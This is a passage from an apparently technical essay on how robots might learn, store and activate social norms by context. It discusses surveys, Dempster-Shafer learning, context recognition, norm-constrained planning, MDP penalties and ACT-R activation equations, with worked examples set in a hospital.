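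People also said yes to 51% of the prescriptions that came from other scenes, so a norm can apply in a context where nobody thinks of naming it. If a designer fills the cube only from what people type, many cells that should hold a norm will be empty, and the robot will miss those norms however well its activation works. The real share is probably below half, because the experimenters left out some norms that would have been absurd elsewhere, such as checking out books in a public restroom, and the ones they kept were more likely to fit.

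A sensible procedure is to use the generation task to find candidates and the recognition task to check each candidate in every context. For prohibitions, the designer can skip the first step and ask about everything the robot can do. This takes less time than it seems. If 30 people each judge all 2,400 pairs in the example above, at 1.5 seconds per pair, the survey takes 30 hours of their combined time. But it can identify a prohibition on unplugging a heart monitor only if someone has put that action on the list.

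Malle and colleagues tested only eight quite distinct scenes. Eight kinds of restaurant would probably share many more norms. Dangerous places, such as a building site, might activate more prohibitions than a beach or a boardroom. The experiments give no direct evidence of how norms are organised in memory, apart from the tendency to name widely shared norms first. Norms might be linked to one another, or they might become active together only because the same features of a scene activate them.

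### Whether the setting itself activates a norm

In *The Silence of the Library*, Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003) proposed that people store situational norms as associations between environments and behaviour, so that an environment can automatically activate the thought of the behaviour and the behaviour itself. They showed participants pictures of environments, then measured how readily the normative behaviour came to mind and what participants did. Participants who saw a picture of a library and had the goal of visiting it lowered their voices. In a follow-up, *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003) examined whether the effect depends on how much a person tends to conform.

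A robot's goal affects which norms it should apply. A robot passing a library on its way to the post office has no reason to go quiet, even though it sees the same building as a visitor does.

Later attempts to replicate well-known priming experiments from this period have often failed, so the claim about behaviour needs more support than the original studies give it. Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg (2008) appeared to extend this work in *Silence and Table Manners*. They reported that an environment makes its norms more relevant when people plan to go there and when it contains traces of other people, such as a glass of wine on a table. Dutch investigators concluded in 2012 that Stapel had fabricated data in dozens of publications, so a designer shouldn't build on this result.

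The response times in the recognition task support a weaker claim, that scenes bring prescriptions to mind, but they have another possible explanation. People may say yes to "reading" in a library quickly because the answer is obvious, whether or not the picture had already activated the norm. A robot can still select norms by activation even if people do it some other way, but its builders can't claim that the method copies a proven human one.

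### Learning norms from many people's judgements

A survey gives the share of people who accept each norm, but a robot also needs a measure of how much evidence it has. The learning algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues produces the kind of uncertainty interval described in the previous section and updates it one person at a time.

Suppose that the norm is "talking is permitted in the library". The robot begins in complete ignorance, with the interval [0, 1]. When a person gives an answer, the robot takes a weighted average of the old interval and the new evidence:

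new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × x

new β = p₁ × old β + p₂ × x

Here x is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the robot trusts what it already believes compared with what it has just heard. (The full algorithm computes a conditional belief and plausibility from the person's answers about all the norms in the context, but for a clear yes or no both come out as 1 or 0.) With invented weights of 0.9 and 0.1, three people change the interval as follows:

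| Answer | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | [0, 1] | 1 |
| Yes | [0.1, 1] | 0.9 |
| No | [0.09, 0.9] | 0.81 |
| Yes | [0.181, 0.91] | 0.729 |

The width shrinks by the same factor each time someone answers, whatever they say. It therefore measures how many people the robot has heard from, while disagreement among them moves the centre.

The first test used 30 people's judgements about a library and a jogging path. Four actions, including running, appeared in both contexts, so an algorithm that learned one value per action would have failed. The tested algorithm learned that people may run on the path but not in the library.

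The second test, in a later paper by Sarathy and colleagues, involves a learner that is unsure which context it is in. As two simulated agents move from the general area of a library into a boardroom, they receive people's judgements about what is permitted. Agent 1 always knows which context it is in, but Agent 2 becomes unsure near the boardroom door and treats what it learns there as evidence about both.

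| Permission | Share of people who agreed | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.0 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

Agent 1's intervals contain the true shares. Agent 2 concludes that people may talk in the library, although most participants said they may not, and its interval excludes the true share of 0.42. Agent 2 is also more confident than Agent 1, with a narrower interval, because it counts evidence from the doorway twice. It comes to believe, to some degree, that people may drink in the library, although it has no data on this.

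A robot that misjudges its context while learning will store a false norm, then activate it every time it correctly recognises the library. The interval won't show the error. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that agents could compare their intervals with each other or with survey results. Here, a comparison with Agent 1 or the survey would reveal the error.

Agent 1 has a smaller defect. Everyone agreed that reading is permitted in the library, but the agent's interval for that norm is [0.63, 1.0], with a centre of only 0.815. The starting interval of [0, 1] still pulls the centre towards 0.5. A robot that compares the centre with a strict threshold, such as 0.9, would reject a unanimous norm until it had heard from more people.

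Both tests replay survey answers, whereas a robot in a real library mostly sees what people do. Sarathy and colleagues let the robot treat a quiet visitor as endorsing a duty to be quiet, but the visitor would look the same if silence were merely allowed. Malle and colleagues point out in their methodology that prohibitions are harder still to learn, because people who obey them give the robot nothing to observe. If no visitor dances or juggles in the reading room, the robot can't tell whether people forbid these things or just don't want to do them.

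### Learning norms from what people say

Language can remove some of this ambiguity. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2021) built a system that extracts norms from simple English sentences. It looks for a behaviour, a context if the sentence mentions one, and either an evaluation ("You should not eat on the bus") or a frequency ("People rarely eat on the bus"). The system stores evaluations and frequencies separately, so it can learn from both "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" without treating them as contradictory.

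The evaluation depends on the verb. "Should" and "must" mean that the behaviour is obligatory, "should not" and "do not" that it is impermissible, and "may" and "can" that it is optional. Olson and Forbus read "you may eat" as optional because they assume that a speaker who meant "you must" would have said so. Strictly, "you may eat" doesn't rule out a duty to eat, since everything obligatory is also permitted.

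When speakers disagree, the system uses Dempster's rule of combination. Suppose that a bus driver says you may eat on the bus and a friend says you should not. The system trusts each statement to degree 0.9 and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. It then multiplies every part of the first statement by every part of the second:

- Optional and impermissible contradict each other: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- Optional, with the friend's part uncommitted: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
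- Impermissible, with the driver's part uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Both uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The rule discards the contradictory 0.81 and rescales the remaining 0.19 to total 1. Optional and impermissible each get about 0.47, and about 0.05 stays uncommitted.

In the full example, another friend says not to eat, a stranger says that you should, and a sign says that you can. After these five statements, the interval is [0.47, 0.48] for both optional and impermissible, which is only 0.01 wide. The averaging method above, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, would still give an interval 0.59 wide after five answers. Dempster's rule therefore makes the robot almost certain, after only five statements, that opinion is evenly divided. By then the rule has discarded 99.8% of the combined weight as contradictory, and a designer might well want the robot to treat that much conflict as a reason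 to ask more people.

The stranger's word also counts for as much as the driver's. Weighting speakers by their likely honesty, as the island visitor in the previous section does, reduces the influence of less trusted ones. If the visitor trusts the whispering islander to degree 0.8 and the scolded barista to degree 0.3, Dempster's rule gives 0.74 to "shoes are optional or forbidden" and 0.08 to "shoes are obligatory", and leaves 0.18 uncommitted, so the barista hardly affects the outcome. The visitor should never trust anyone completely, because a single speaker with a weight of 1 would override everyone who disagrees. The rule also assumes that sources are independent, so it would count ten passengers who had all read the same sign as ten separate witnesses.

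Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that express norms and 135 that don't, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised all 100 and wrongly found norms in four of the others. It then answered all 94 test questions correctly. But Olson and Forbus had written or simplified many of the sentences themselves, and the questions asked only about norms that the system had just read. The test shows that the system can store and combine what people tell it in plain sentences, but not how it would cope with a nurse who says "we don't really do that here".

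### Whose norms the robot collects

All these methods record what a group of people believes, so the choice of group affects the result. In the first experiment of 2021, 82% of the participants were white, their average age was about 35, and all came from an online marketplace for small jobs. A hospital that surveyed only its own staff might collect the norm "no more than two visitors at a bed". A robot that enforced it would offend a family whose community expects everyone to gather around a dying relative, and the people who compiled the norms might not know about that expectation.

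If experts or managers choose the norms instead, they will tend to include ones they think are good for people, so the robot may disapprove of a patient eating cake even though the patient has every right to. Letting the users vote avoids this paternalism but lets 51% of them impose a norm on the other 49%. Majorities have also supported cruel norms, including racial segregation, and an accurate survey would have recorded those too.

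Surveys can also be inaccurate in a way that is hard to detect. Sometimes most members of a group privately dislike a norm but follow it because each believes that the others approve, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Studies found this with heavy drinking among American students. If a designer asks such a group what people are supposed to do, they will report the norm, and if a robot watches them, it will see them follow it. When the robot then follows the norm too, it adds to the appearance that everyone approves. Similarly, people may sincerely reject a norm but keep following it out of habit, as when colleagues who believe in equality still listen less carefully to women who give instructions.

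Norms also change, sometimes within weeks, as handshakes did in 2020. The first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it, and the weights in the averaging algorithm determine how quickly the robot responds to both. If p₂ is 0.1, seven new observations outweigh everything the robot believed before, so a handful of rude visitors could change its norms. If p₂ is much smaller, the robot would keep offering its hand long after everyone else had stopped.

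A robot's presence can also create new norms. Patients may learn not to ask it for painkillers, and people who get used to giving machines blunt orders may start speaking to each other that way. The surveys don't cover such norms because their questions are about what a person should do in a scene. Malle and colleagues expect people to hold a robot to the same prescriptions, but these experiments didn't test that.

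The best reply is that the starting norm base can be expanded and corrected. For a robot nurse's assistant, Malle and colleagues would supplement surveys with training materials, hospital manuals and interviews with the various people affected. Members of the community would then correct the robot in simulated tasks before it enters the ward. The robot can point out where its teachers contradict each other, which may lead them to notice biases in their own norms. Collecting no norms wouldn't avoid bias either, because the robot would then follow whatever habits its programmers happened to build in.

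This reply works fairly well against bias and outdated norms, provided that the interviews include patients and minorities as well as staff. It is weaker against pluralistic ignorance, because the people who correct the robot are the ones hiding their opinions. A designer could ask two anonymous questions about each norm, "Do you think people should do this?" and "Do you think others here believe they should?", and treat a large gap between the answers as a warning. Where a community is divided, the base can keep a separate record for each group. If nearly everyone sincerely supports a cruel norm, none of this helps, and the designer has to decide to leave the norm out.

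## Recognising the context and deciding what activates a norm

A finished norm base lists the norms of each context, but a robot entering a room still has to work out which norms to activate. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* explored two models of this step, and in 2019 Malle and colleagues restated them as two approaches a robot builder can take.

In the context-first route, the robot combines features of the scene with what it already knows until one context is likely enough. That context then activates its whole norm set. In the cue-first route, each feature the robot notices, such as a chair, someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, activates its own norms, and the robot never identifies a context. This relies on the features of a context occurring together. A lectern, rows of seats and a speaker are usually in the same room, so the norms they activate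 should add up to the norm set of a lecture.

According to Malle and colleagues, nobody knows exactly how people recognise contexts or how contexts activate norms. A designer therefore can't choose an approach from psychology alone and has to compare what each one would do.

### Four rooms

Suppose a hospital delivery robot enters a patient's room at night and detects a bed, a drip, dim light and a person lying still. For the context-first route, the designer has stored a set of norms for "patient's room at night": speak softly, leave the ceiling light off, don't touch the drip, and don't mention the patient's diagnosis in front of visitors. For the cue-first route, the designer has linked the person lying still to "speak softly", the dim light to "leave the ceiling light off", and the drip to "don't touch the drip".

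When all the usual cues are present, context-first and cue-first robots behave in nearly the same way. The context-first robot has a small advantage because some norms have no visible cue. For example, nothing in the room signals a rule about diagnoses, so the designer of a cue-first robot has to attach that rule to something else, such as the bed.

Suppose a nurse has left the ceiling light on. The context-first robot can still use the bed, the drip, the motionless person and its clock. If these are enough to identify the context, it activates the whole norm set. The cue-first robot loses only the norms that depended on dim light, which does little harm here. But if the designer had linked "speak softly" to dim light alone, the robot would wake the patient. The context-first robot, by contrast, misses every norm in the set at once if the missing cue leaves the likelihood of the context just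 below the required threshold.

A child's birthday party on a hospital ward mixes two contexts. There are beds and drips, but also a cake, balloons and a singing family. A context-first robot must choose one label, so it will either hush the family or join in the singing and ignore the drip. The designer could add "birthday party on a ward" to the list of contexts, but hospitals also hold school lessons, religious services and screenings of football finals. Twelve places and ten kinds of event make 120 combinations. A cue-first robot needs no new entry, because the drip and the cake each activate their own norms. It may activate both "speak softly" and "sing along", so it needs a way to resolve the conflict.

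The robot may also misidentify the room. If someone has left boxes and spare beds in a patient's room, a context-first robot might take it for a storeroom. It would then activate all the norms for a storeroom, such as switching on the light before moving, and none of those for a patient's room. A cue-first robot would still respond to the person lying still. But it would do worse than the context-first robot in a real storeroom, where a spare bed might be enough to activate the norms of the ward.

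Mistakes about the context are easy to correct. In the training game in Malle and colleagues' 2020 methodology, people comment on the robot's proposed actions. A teacher can tell the robot that it isn't in the patient's room, and that one correction replaces the whole norm set. With a cue-first robot, the teacher would have to find and correct the faulty links one at a time.

The context-first route therefore suits a robot with a few familiar workplaces, while the cue-first route works better when situations mix. Malle and colleagues recommend limiting the robot's contexts with either route, for example by deploying it only in a nursing home or only to clear tables in a cafeteria. The designer can then list reliable indicators of each context, and the robot can look for those instead of scanning everything in view.

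Both routes require the robot to perceive how people and objects are related. A nurse beside a bed and a nurse asleep in it involve the same two objects, but different norms apply. In 2019, before current vision models, Malle and colleagues considered artificial agents unable to recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role performing a certain action in a certain place.

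### Letting norms and contexts constrain each other

Malle and colleagues also suggest combining the routes. A few conspicuous cues activate some norms, these norms narrow down the context, and the context then predicts further norms. In the hospital, this might work as follows:

1. Through a half-open door, the robot sees a hand-sanitiser dispenser and a person lying still. The dispenser activates "clean your hands on entering", and the person activates "speak softly".
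2. The robot looks for contexts whose norm sets contain both norms. The kitchen has only the norm about hands and the chapel only the norm about voices. The patient's room has both, so it becomes the robot's hypothesis.
3. The hypothesis directs the robot's attention to features peculiar to patients' rooms, such as a call button or a chart. Finding them supports the hypothesis, while finding a massage table and candles counts against it.
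4. The context predicts other norms, such as leaving the ceiling light off at night. The robot can test a prediction by watching whether the nurses follow the norm, or by calculating how likely it is to apply together with the norms that are already active.

The third step also saves work. A room with 30 objects has 435 pairs, and each pair could be related in many ways, so the robot can't examine every relation. A hypothesis lets the robot check only the few that would confirm or refute it.

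The second step works best with prescriptions, because prohibitions appear in more contexts and so rule out fewer of them. The step can also show that a scene mixes contexts. At the birthday party, no stored context contains the norms for both the drip and the cake, which is a reason for the robot to keep both sets rather than choose one.

Norms and context can reinforce each other in the robot's reasoning without any new evidence. Suppose the robot enters a training room and mistakes a mannequin for a patient. The mannequin activates "speak softly", which supports the hypothesis "patient's room", which activates "speak softly" again. The robot may count one misleading object twice, much as the simulated learner at the boardroom door counted the same judgements for two contexts. A designer can prevent this by letting only new observations raise the robot's confidence, such as those it makes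 by looking for a call button or watching the nurses. Calculating which norms usually apply together shouldn't raise it, because the calculation uses only what the robot already believed.

### Context variants

Even a correct context label can be too coarse. A robot should be quiet in a patient's room, but it should also answer the patient's questions and announce itself when it brings medication. If the label "patient's room" activates all three norms, the first conflicts with the other two.

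Malle and colleagues solve this with variants of a context. They would start with about a dozen broad contexts, such as the hallway, the nurses' break room and the patient's room, which an image-recognition network could identify from photos or video. The robot then uses finer details to distinguish, for example, entering the room when the patient is alone, when a doctor is present and when a visitor is present. These variants share most of their norms and differ in a few. The three norms above become:

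- In a patient's room, be quiet.
- In a patient's room, when the patient asks a question, answer it.
- In a patient's room, when delivering medication, announce yourself.

A robot that arrives with medication now matches both the general context and the delivery variant, so the designer has to decide how the two sets of norms combine. If the more specific norm replaces the general norm "be quiet", the robot may announce itself at full volume at three in the morning. If "be quiet" stays active and limits its volume, the robot can announce itself softly. A hospital that wants the robot to wait outside when the patient is asleep needs a further variant.

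Malle and colleagues mention two ways to store variants. A conjunction lists all the features together, such as "patient's room and delivering medication". A nested conditional puts one test inside another, so the robot checks for a delivery only after it has recognised a patient's room. Nesting limits how many tests the robot runs, but if it misses an early feature, it never tests for the later ones.

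The number of variants can grow quickly. Four yes-or-no features, such as whether a visitor is present or the patient is asleep, divide each context into 16 variants, so a dozen contexts would have 192. Most of these would have the same norms as similar variants, so a designer should store only those that change at least one norm. Malle and colleagues would define some variants in advance and let the robot learn others from a teacher who corrects it and points out the features that identify a context.

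### Prescriptions from the context, prohibitions from the action

Recognising a context doesn't have to activate every norm associated with it. People who see a scene quickly think of its prescriptions but are poor at thinking of its prohibitions, so a robot can reasonably handle the two types of norm differently.

Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions of any context it is in, partly because people there will expect it to follow them. But there is no limit to how many prohibitions could apply. In the patient's room, they include bans on playing the trumpet, frying onions and repainting the walls, and a robot gains nothing by activating these when it enters.

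Under the resulting design rule, the context activates prescriptions, and the robot checks prohibitions when it considers an action. At the patient's door, the robot activates "speak softly" and "announce yourself", which become goals. It looks up the prohibitions stored under "unplug" only when it considers unplugging a device to charge its battery, and then tests whether any applies in this room. If a norm base has 1,000 prohibitions spread evenly over 200 actions, each lookup returns five. The robot still has to know its context, because most of those five will hold only in some places.

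Checking actions isn't enough, because a robot can break a prohibition without choosing to do anything. For example, its cooling fan may be too loud for a room where someone is asleep. The robot should therefore also check its own state against the prohibitions on states when it enters a room. A designer may also want to keep a few grave prohibitions active all the time. A robot need not copy people's slowness in recalling prohibitions if it has the capacity to do better.

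The difference between prohibitions and prescriptions also affects how the robot evaluates its plans. Malle and colleagues would penalise the robot for breaking a prohibition or neglecting a prescription. They would not reward it for complying with a norm, because a robot rewarded for compliance could collect endless rewards for all the prohibitions it is not violating.

### A robot that refuses to take pictures in the washroom

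In *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) built a check of this kind into DIARC, a robot architecture with components for vision, planning and language. Their robot recognises the context first, and each context is a place.

The robot recognises places using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances in every direction and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. The software divides the cloud into small cubes, extracts several kinds of features from each, and weights both cubes and features by how well they represent places. It then outputs a label such as "corridor". LiDAR works in poor light, which would help on a ward at night, and a person standing nearby blocks less of its view than of a camera's.

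DIARC's goal manager passes this label to a task planner, along with the goal, the actions available to the robot, and the conditions and effects of each action. The planner turns each norm into a constraint that has to hold at every step of the plan. The norm

in(washroom) ⟹ forbidden(take picture)

becomes

at every step: not (in the washroom and picture taken)

The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and satisfies every constraint. If there isn't one, it returns an "unsatisfiable core", a minimal set of goals, norms and action conditions that can't all hold at once.

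In the test scenario, a robot in a university building receives the command "report occupants" in a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. Before it can report the occupants, it has to make a noise to get their attention and then take a picture. In the corridor, the lab and the study room, the planner returned a plan to make the noise, take the picture and report the occupants. In the washroom it returned no plan, only a core showing that taking a picture is incompatible with being there.

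DIARC's earlier goal manager could refuse a forbidden action, but it had to forbid the action everywhere or not at all. It also checked only the robot's next action, so in the washroom the robot would have made the noise before finding that it couldn't take the picture. The new planner rejects the command before the robot does anything, and the robot could use the reason in the core to explain its refusal.

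Jackson and colleagues tested one prohibition in four places. They replayed LiDAR data recorded beforehand, and the robot didn't carry out the plans. People had supplied the norms and the list of places in advance. The test shows that the components can work together, but gives little evidence of how often they would fail. If the software labelled a washroom as a study room, the planner would approve taking a picture there, and no later step would stop it.

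The labels also don't allow for variants. During a fire, someone might need to know whether anyone is still in the washroom, but the robot would still refuse the command. Asking aloud whether anyone is there would break no norm, but the robot has only one way to report occupants.

The exact wording of a constraint matters too. This one refers to the fact that the robot has taken a picture, and in planning languages of this type a fact stays true until an action cancels it. Suppose a single plan required the robot to photograph the lab and then drive into the washroom. The planner would reject it unless the designer had added something to cancel the fact, even though the robot would never use its camera in the washroom. The scenario avoids this problem because the robot receives a separate command in each place.

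Jackson and colleagues similarly translate an obligation into a constraint that, at every step, the robot must not be in the context without the required action or state. This works well for lasting states, such as keeping the ceiling light off, but poorly for single actions. A robot that is already in the patient's room and hasn't announced itself violates the constraint at the first step, so the planner can't find any acceptable plan, even one where the robot announces itself now. The design rule avoids this problem by turning such prescriptions into goals.

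### Planning with only the active norms

A planner can also weigh norms against the benefits of a task. *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019), a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, does this with Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process models a task by listing the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each transition. A program can use this model to calculate a policy that earns the most reward in the long run.

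Krishnamoorthy begins with a model of the task that contains no norms. When a set of norms i is active, he changes the reward:

Rᵢ = R₀ + Bᵢ

R₀ is the reward for the task alone, and Bᵢ is the penalty for violating the active norms, which is zero or negative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a delivery earns 10 if the robot takes a short cut through a patient's room and 7 if it goes round. By day it takes the short cut. At night, a norm against passing through patients' rooms adds a penalty of −5, so the short cut earns only 5 and the robot goes round. If the delivery is urgent and the long way earns only 2, the robot takes the short cut despite the penalty. The planner of Jackson and colleagues would never allow this. Most people would probably want a robot to be that strict about a camera in a washroom, but not about a short cut with urgent medication.

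Each norm adds information to every state. If the robot includes all N of its norms in one model, the calculation takes time proportional to x^N, where x is the factor by which each extra norm multiplies the work. Krishnamoorthy instead prepares a small model for each group of norms that can be active together, which takes time proportional to x^K for a group of K norms. While working, the robot checks which norms are active in its current state and follows the policy of the matching model.

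For example, suppose x is 4 and the robot has ten norms, of which at most three are ever active together. The single large model takes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, units of time, while a model of three norms takes 4³, or 64. Even if the designer prepares a model for every possible group of zero to three norms, the total is 8,441 units, about 1/124 of the time the single large model takes.

Krishnamoorthy compared the two approaches on randomly generated tasks and norms, so that his choice of examples wouldn't favour either. He reports that the small models took orders of magnitude less computation than the large one and earned only slightly less reward. Adding a norm also takes less computation, because the designer has to recalculate only the models that involve it. But the reduction depends on how many norms are active at once, and random norms may overlap less than real ones, many of which apply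 together in the same room. If all the norms interact, the method has to build the large model anyway.

Switching between small models can also trap the robot. Suppose it leaves a corridor because of a norm against waiting there and enters a patient's room, then leaves the room because of a norm against lingering near sleeping patients. Each model's policy is correct for the norms it includes, but neither model includes both norms, so the robot would keep going back and forth. Krishnamoorthy's robot checks whether it is repeating the same state and action, and if so, switches to a model that contains the norms of both places, whose policy leads it out of the loop.

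### Finding the active norms with a tree

The small models are useful only if the robot can identify which norms are active. Krishnamoorthy identifies the active norms with a context tree, a series of yes-or-no tests about the scene. Each result determines the next test, so the robot skips tests that are irrelevant to its location. It might check for food allergies in the kitchen but not in the bathroom.

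In a simple example, the robot first checks whether the hallway is on fire. If it is, the robot checks whether its owner is in the hallway, and then whether the owner is approaching the fire. If so, it protects the owner. If the owner is absent or not approaching the fire, the robot puts the fire out.

Krishnamoorthy also attaches norms to the intermediate points of the tree. If smoke hides the owner, or there is no time for another test, the robot can still act on the answers it has. It has detected that the hallway is on fire, so it puts out the fire. This is a practical way to handle a missing cue, but the robot may fight the fire while its unseen owner walks into it.

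He built a larger tree from scenarios with 11 kinds of contextual information, for which people had rated the priority of each type of norm from 1 to 7. The tree predicts these priorities, and a norm becomes active if its predicted priority passes a threshold. The program puts the tests that best separate the scenarios near the top, and the most useful test was whether there was danger. The robot then checks its location if there is danger and its task if there isn't. If the robot is wrong about danger, it goes down the wrong half of the tree, where every later test may be irrelevant.

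In a scenario built in the game Minecraft, a fire breaks out on a stove as a child enters the kitchen. If the child approaches the fire, the robot leads the child away and then puts the fire out. If the child goes to the window, the robot deals with the fire first. The place and the people are the same in both cases, but whether the child is near the fire determines which norm comes first. When there is no fire, the robot does nothing even if the child walks up to the stove, which many parents would consider a missed norm.

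Krishnamoorthy tested the tree against a plain list of scenarios on randomly generated contexts, and the tree needed far less memory and search time. The tests did not measure whether the tree activates the norms that people would choose.

When the robot encounters something new, it substitutes the most similar thing it knows. In Krishnamoorthy's example, the robot has seen its owner cook in the kitchen, but never a guest, so it treats the guest as the owner and activates the same norms. The program considers two kinds of people similar if they have appeared in scenarios with the same or similar places and tasks. That may be good enough for cooking, but in a hospital, doctors and visitors both appear in patients' rooms and talk to the same patients. A robot that has never met a visitor might treat one as a doctor and read out the patient's test results.

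## Calculating activation from incomplete cues

A robot at a patient's door may see the bed but not the patient's face. When cues are missing, Krishnamoorthy's tree falls back on a more general norm, while spreading activation adds up the cues the robot does detect. The best-known equations for this calculation come from ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that John Anderson and his colleagues developed to model human thought.

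### The activation equation of ACT-R

ACT-R stores facts as chunks, which are records with labelled slots. The chunk for "the lawyer is in the store", for example, has one slot for the person and one for the place. Every chunk i has an activation Aᵢ, which the ACT-R Tutorial's *Unit 5* (2005) defines as:

Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ + Σₖ PMₖᵢ + ε

A chunk's activation is the sum of its base level, the activation it receives from the current cues, a mismatch term that is zero or negative, and random noise. ACT-R retrieves the candidate with the highest activation, unless that activation is below the threshold.

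The base level Bᵢ reflects how often and how recently the program has used the chunk:

Bᵢ = ln(Σ t^(−d))

Here t is the time since a particular use, and the sum includes every use. Anderson et al., in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, report that 0.5 has become the default for d, so a use t hours ago contributes 1/√t. Suppose a hospital robot applied the norm "speak softly" 1, 4 and 9 hours ago. The contributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.33, and the logarithm of their sum is 0.61. If the robot applied its evacuation norm only once, in a drill 100 hours ago, that norm's base level is ln(0.1), or −2.30. (Measuring time in seconds would lower both values by the same amount.)

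This works well for memory because the formula approximates the log odds that a person will need the item again. It works poorly for norms that matter most in emergencies. The evacuation norm starts 2.9 below "speak softly", and with typical settings the cues can add at most 2, so the evacuation norm would still rank lower when the fire alarm is ringing.

A designer can avoid this by giving every norm the same base level. *Malware Task Identification* (2015), which uses ACT-R's equations to classify malicious software, gives every class the same base level in one of its two versions and uses the log of each class's frequency in the other. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) instead gives each memory its own decay rate, which a designer could set to zero for the evacuation norm. It also adds a bonus for salience, but this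 would activate important norms in the wrong rooms, such as the surgical norm in the hospital café.

### Cues and the fan effect

The second term adds up the activation that spreads from the cues. Wⱼ is the attention that cue j receives, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of its link to chunk i. ACT-R divides a total attention of 1 equally, so each of n cues gets 1/n. The link strength is:

Sⱼᵢ = S − ln(fanⱼ)

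S is a constant, and the fan is the number of facts associated with the cue. The more facts share a cue, the less it activates each of them. Anderson had found this fan effect in experiments with sentences.

The ACT-R Tutorial works through two of those sentences with S set to 1.6. Its software adds one to every fan because each concept also has a link to itself. "Lawyer" and "store" appear in one sentence each, so both have a fan of 2 and a strength of 1.6 − ln 2 = 0.907. Each gets half of the attention, and the chunk "the lawyer is in the store" receives 0.907 in total. "Hippie" appears in three sentences and "bank" in two, so their strengths are 0.214 and 0.501, and "the hippie is in the bank" receives 0.358.

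ACT-R also predicts retrieval time, as F × e^(−A), where F is a constant. With F set to 0.63 seconds, the model predicts 0.25 seconds to retrieve the lawyer sentence and 0.44 seconds to retrieve the hippie sentence. With the time for reading and pressing a key included, it predicts 1.08 seconds when the person and place each appear in one sentence and 1.34 seconds when each appears in three. People took 1.11 and 1.36 seconds. The match is close, but the modellers had chosen S and F to fit these data.

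The fan effect also persists after practice. Anderson et al. describe an experiment in which people practised the same sentences for ten days. By the end, they recognised the high-fan sentences faster than they had recognised the low-fan ones at the start, but they still recognised the low-fan ones faster. *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity* reports a fan effect even among words that are merely similar in meaning, so a robot that copied human memory closely would let stretchers and sofas weaken the links from beds.

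The formula makes sense when only one fact can be the right one. If a cue points to n equally likely facts, each has a probability of 1/n, whose logarithm is −ln(n). In the experiments, at most one studied sentence matched the test sentence, so the facts about the hippie competed.

Norms in the same context usually don't compete. A bed may call for speaking softly, leaving the side rails up and asking before moving the blanket, all at once. Learning the third norm gives the robot no reason to doubt the first two. But if S is 2, a typical value, the formula reduces the strength of the bed's link to each of those two from 1.31 to 0.90. With eight norms the strength falls below zero, and seeing a bed starts to suppress every norm about beds. A large norm base would need a much higher S or a different way of counting. For example, the designer could count the contexts a cue occurs in, rather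 than the norms it is linked to. Chairs would then have weak links because they are in nearly every room, while drips would keep strong links however many norms concern them.

### Mismatches and noise

The mismatch term lets ACT-R retrieve a chunk that doesn't quite fit the request. For each value specified in the request, M is 0 if the chunk has the same value and, by default, −1 if it has a different one. The modeller can choose a number in between for similar values, and P scales the whole penalty. The ACT-R Tutorial gives the example of someone who has studied "the titan is in the bank" and wrongly accepts "the giant is in the bank", a mistake that a program that requires exact matches couldn't make.

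It also could never apply a norm about beds to a patient on a stretcher. If the similarity between a bed and a stretcher were −0.3, the norm's activation would fall by 0.3, and the norm might still be active.

In another model from the tutorial, the program recalls the digits 1 to 9 in groups of three. It requests the second digit of the second group, which is 5. The chunk for 5 matches perfectly, but random noise lowers its activation to −0.241. The chunk for 6 loses 0.5 in activation because it is third in the group, but noise of +0.465 brings it to −0.035, so the program recalls 6. Later, noise puts the chunk for 9 below the threshold, so the program fails to recall it even though it also matches perfectly. The first error corresponds to a false activation of a norm, and the second to a missed norm.

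Because of the noise, the equation gives only a probability that a chunk passes the threshold τ:

P(retrieval) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

The constant s measures the amount of noise and is typically about 0.4. A chunk at the threshold has a 50% chance of being retrieved. Noise causes more errors when the cues receive little total attention, because the right chunk's activation is then closer to that of the others. *A computational investigation of sources of variability in sentence comprehension difficulty* (2017) uses this property to model aphasia, a language impairment. ACT-R needs noise to reproduce human errors, but a robot builder has no reason to reproduce them, and *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* allows a program to set the noise to zero.

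### From facts to norms

None of these works applies the equation to norms. Researchers have used it for remembered sentences, malware and, in *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025), personalised recommendations. In 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that there was no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. A designer who uses the equation for a robot's norms would therefore have to adapt it from these other uses, and change more than the contents of the chunks.

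One necessary change is to retrieve a whole set of norms when the robot enters a room. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) reports that both architectures retrieve one item at a time. Both can inhibit recently retrieved items, so the robot could retrieve norms one after another until none was above the threshold. Activating every norm above the threshold at once is simpler.

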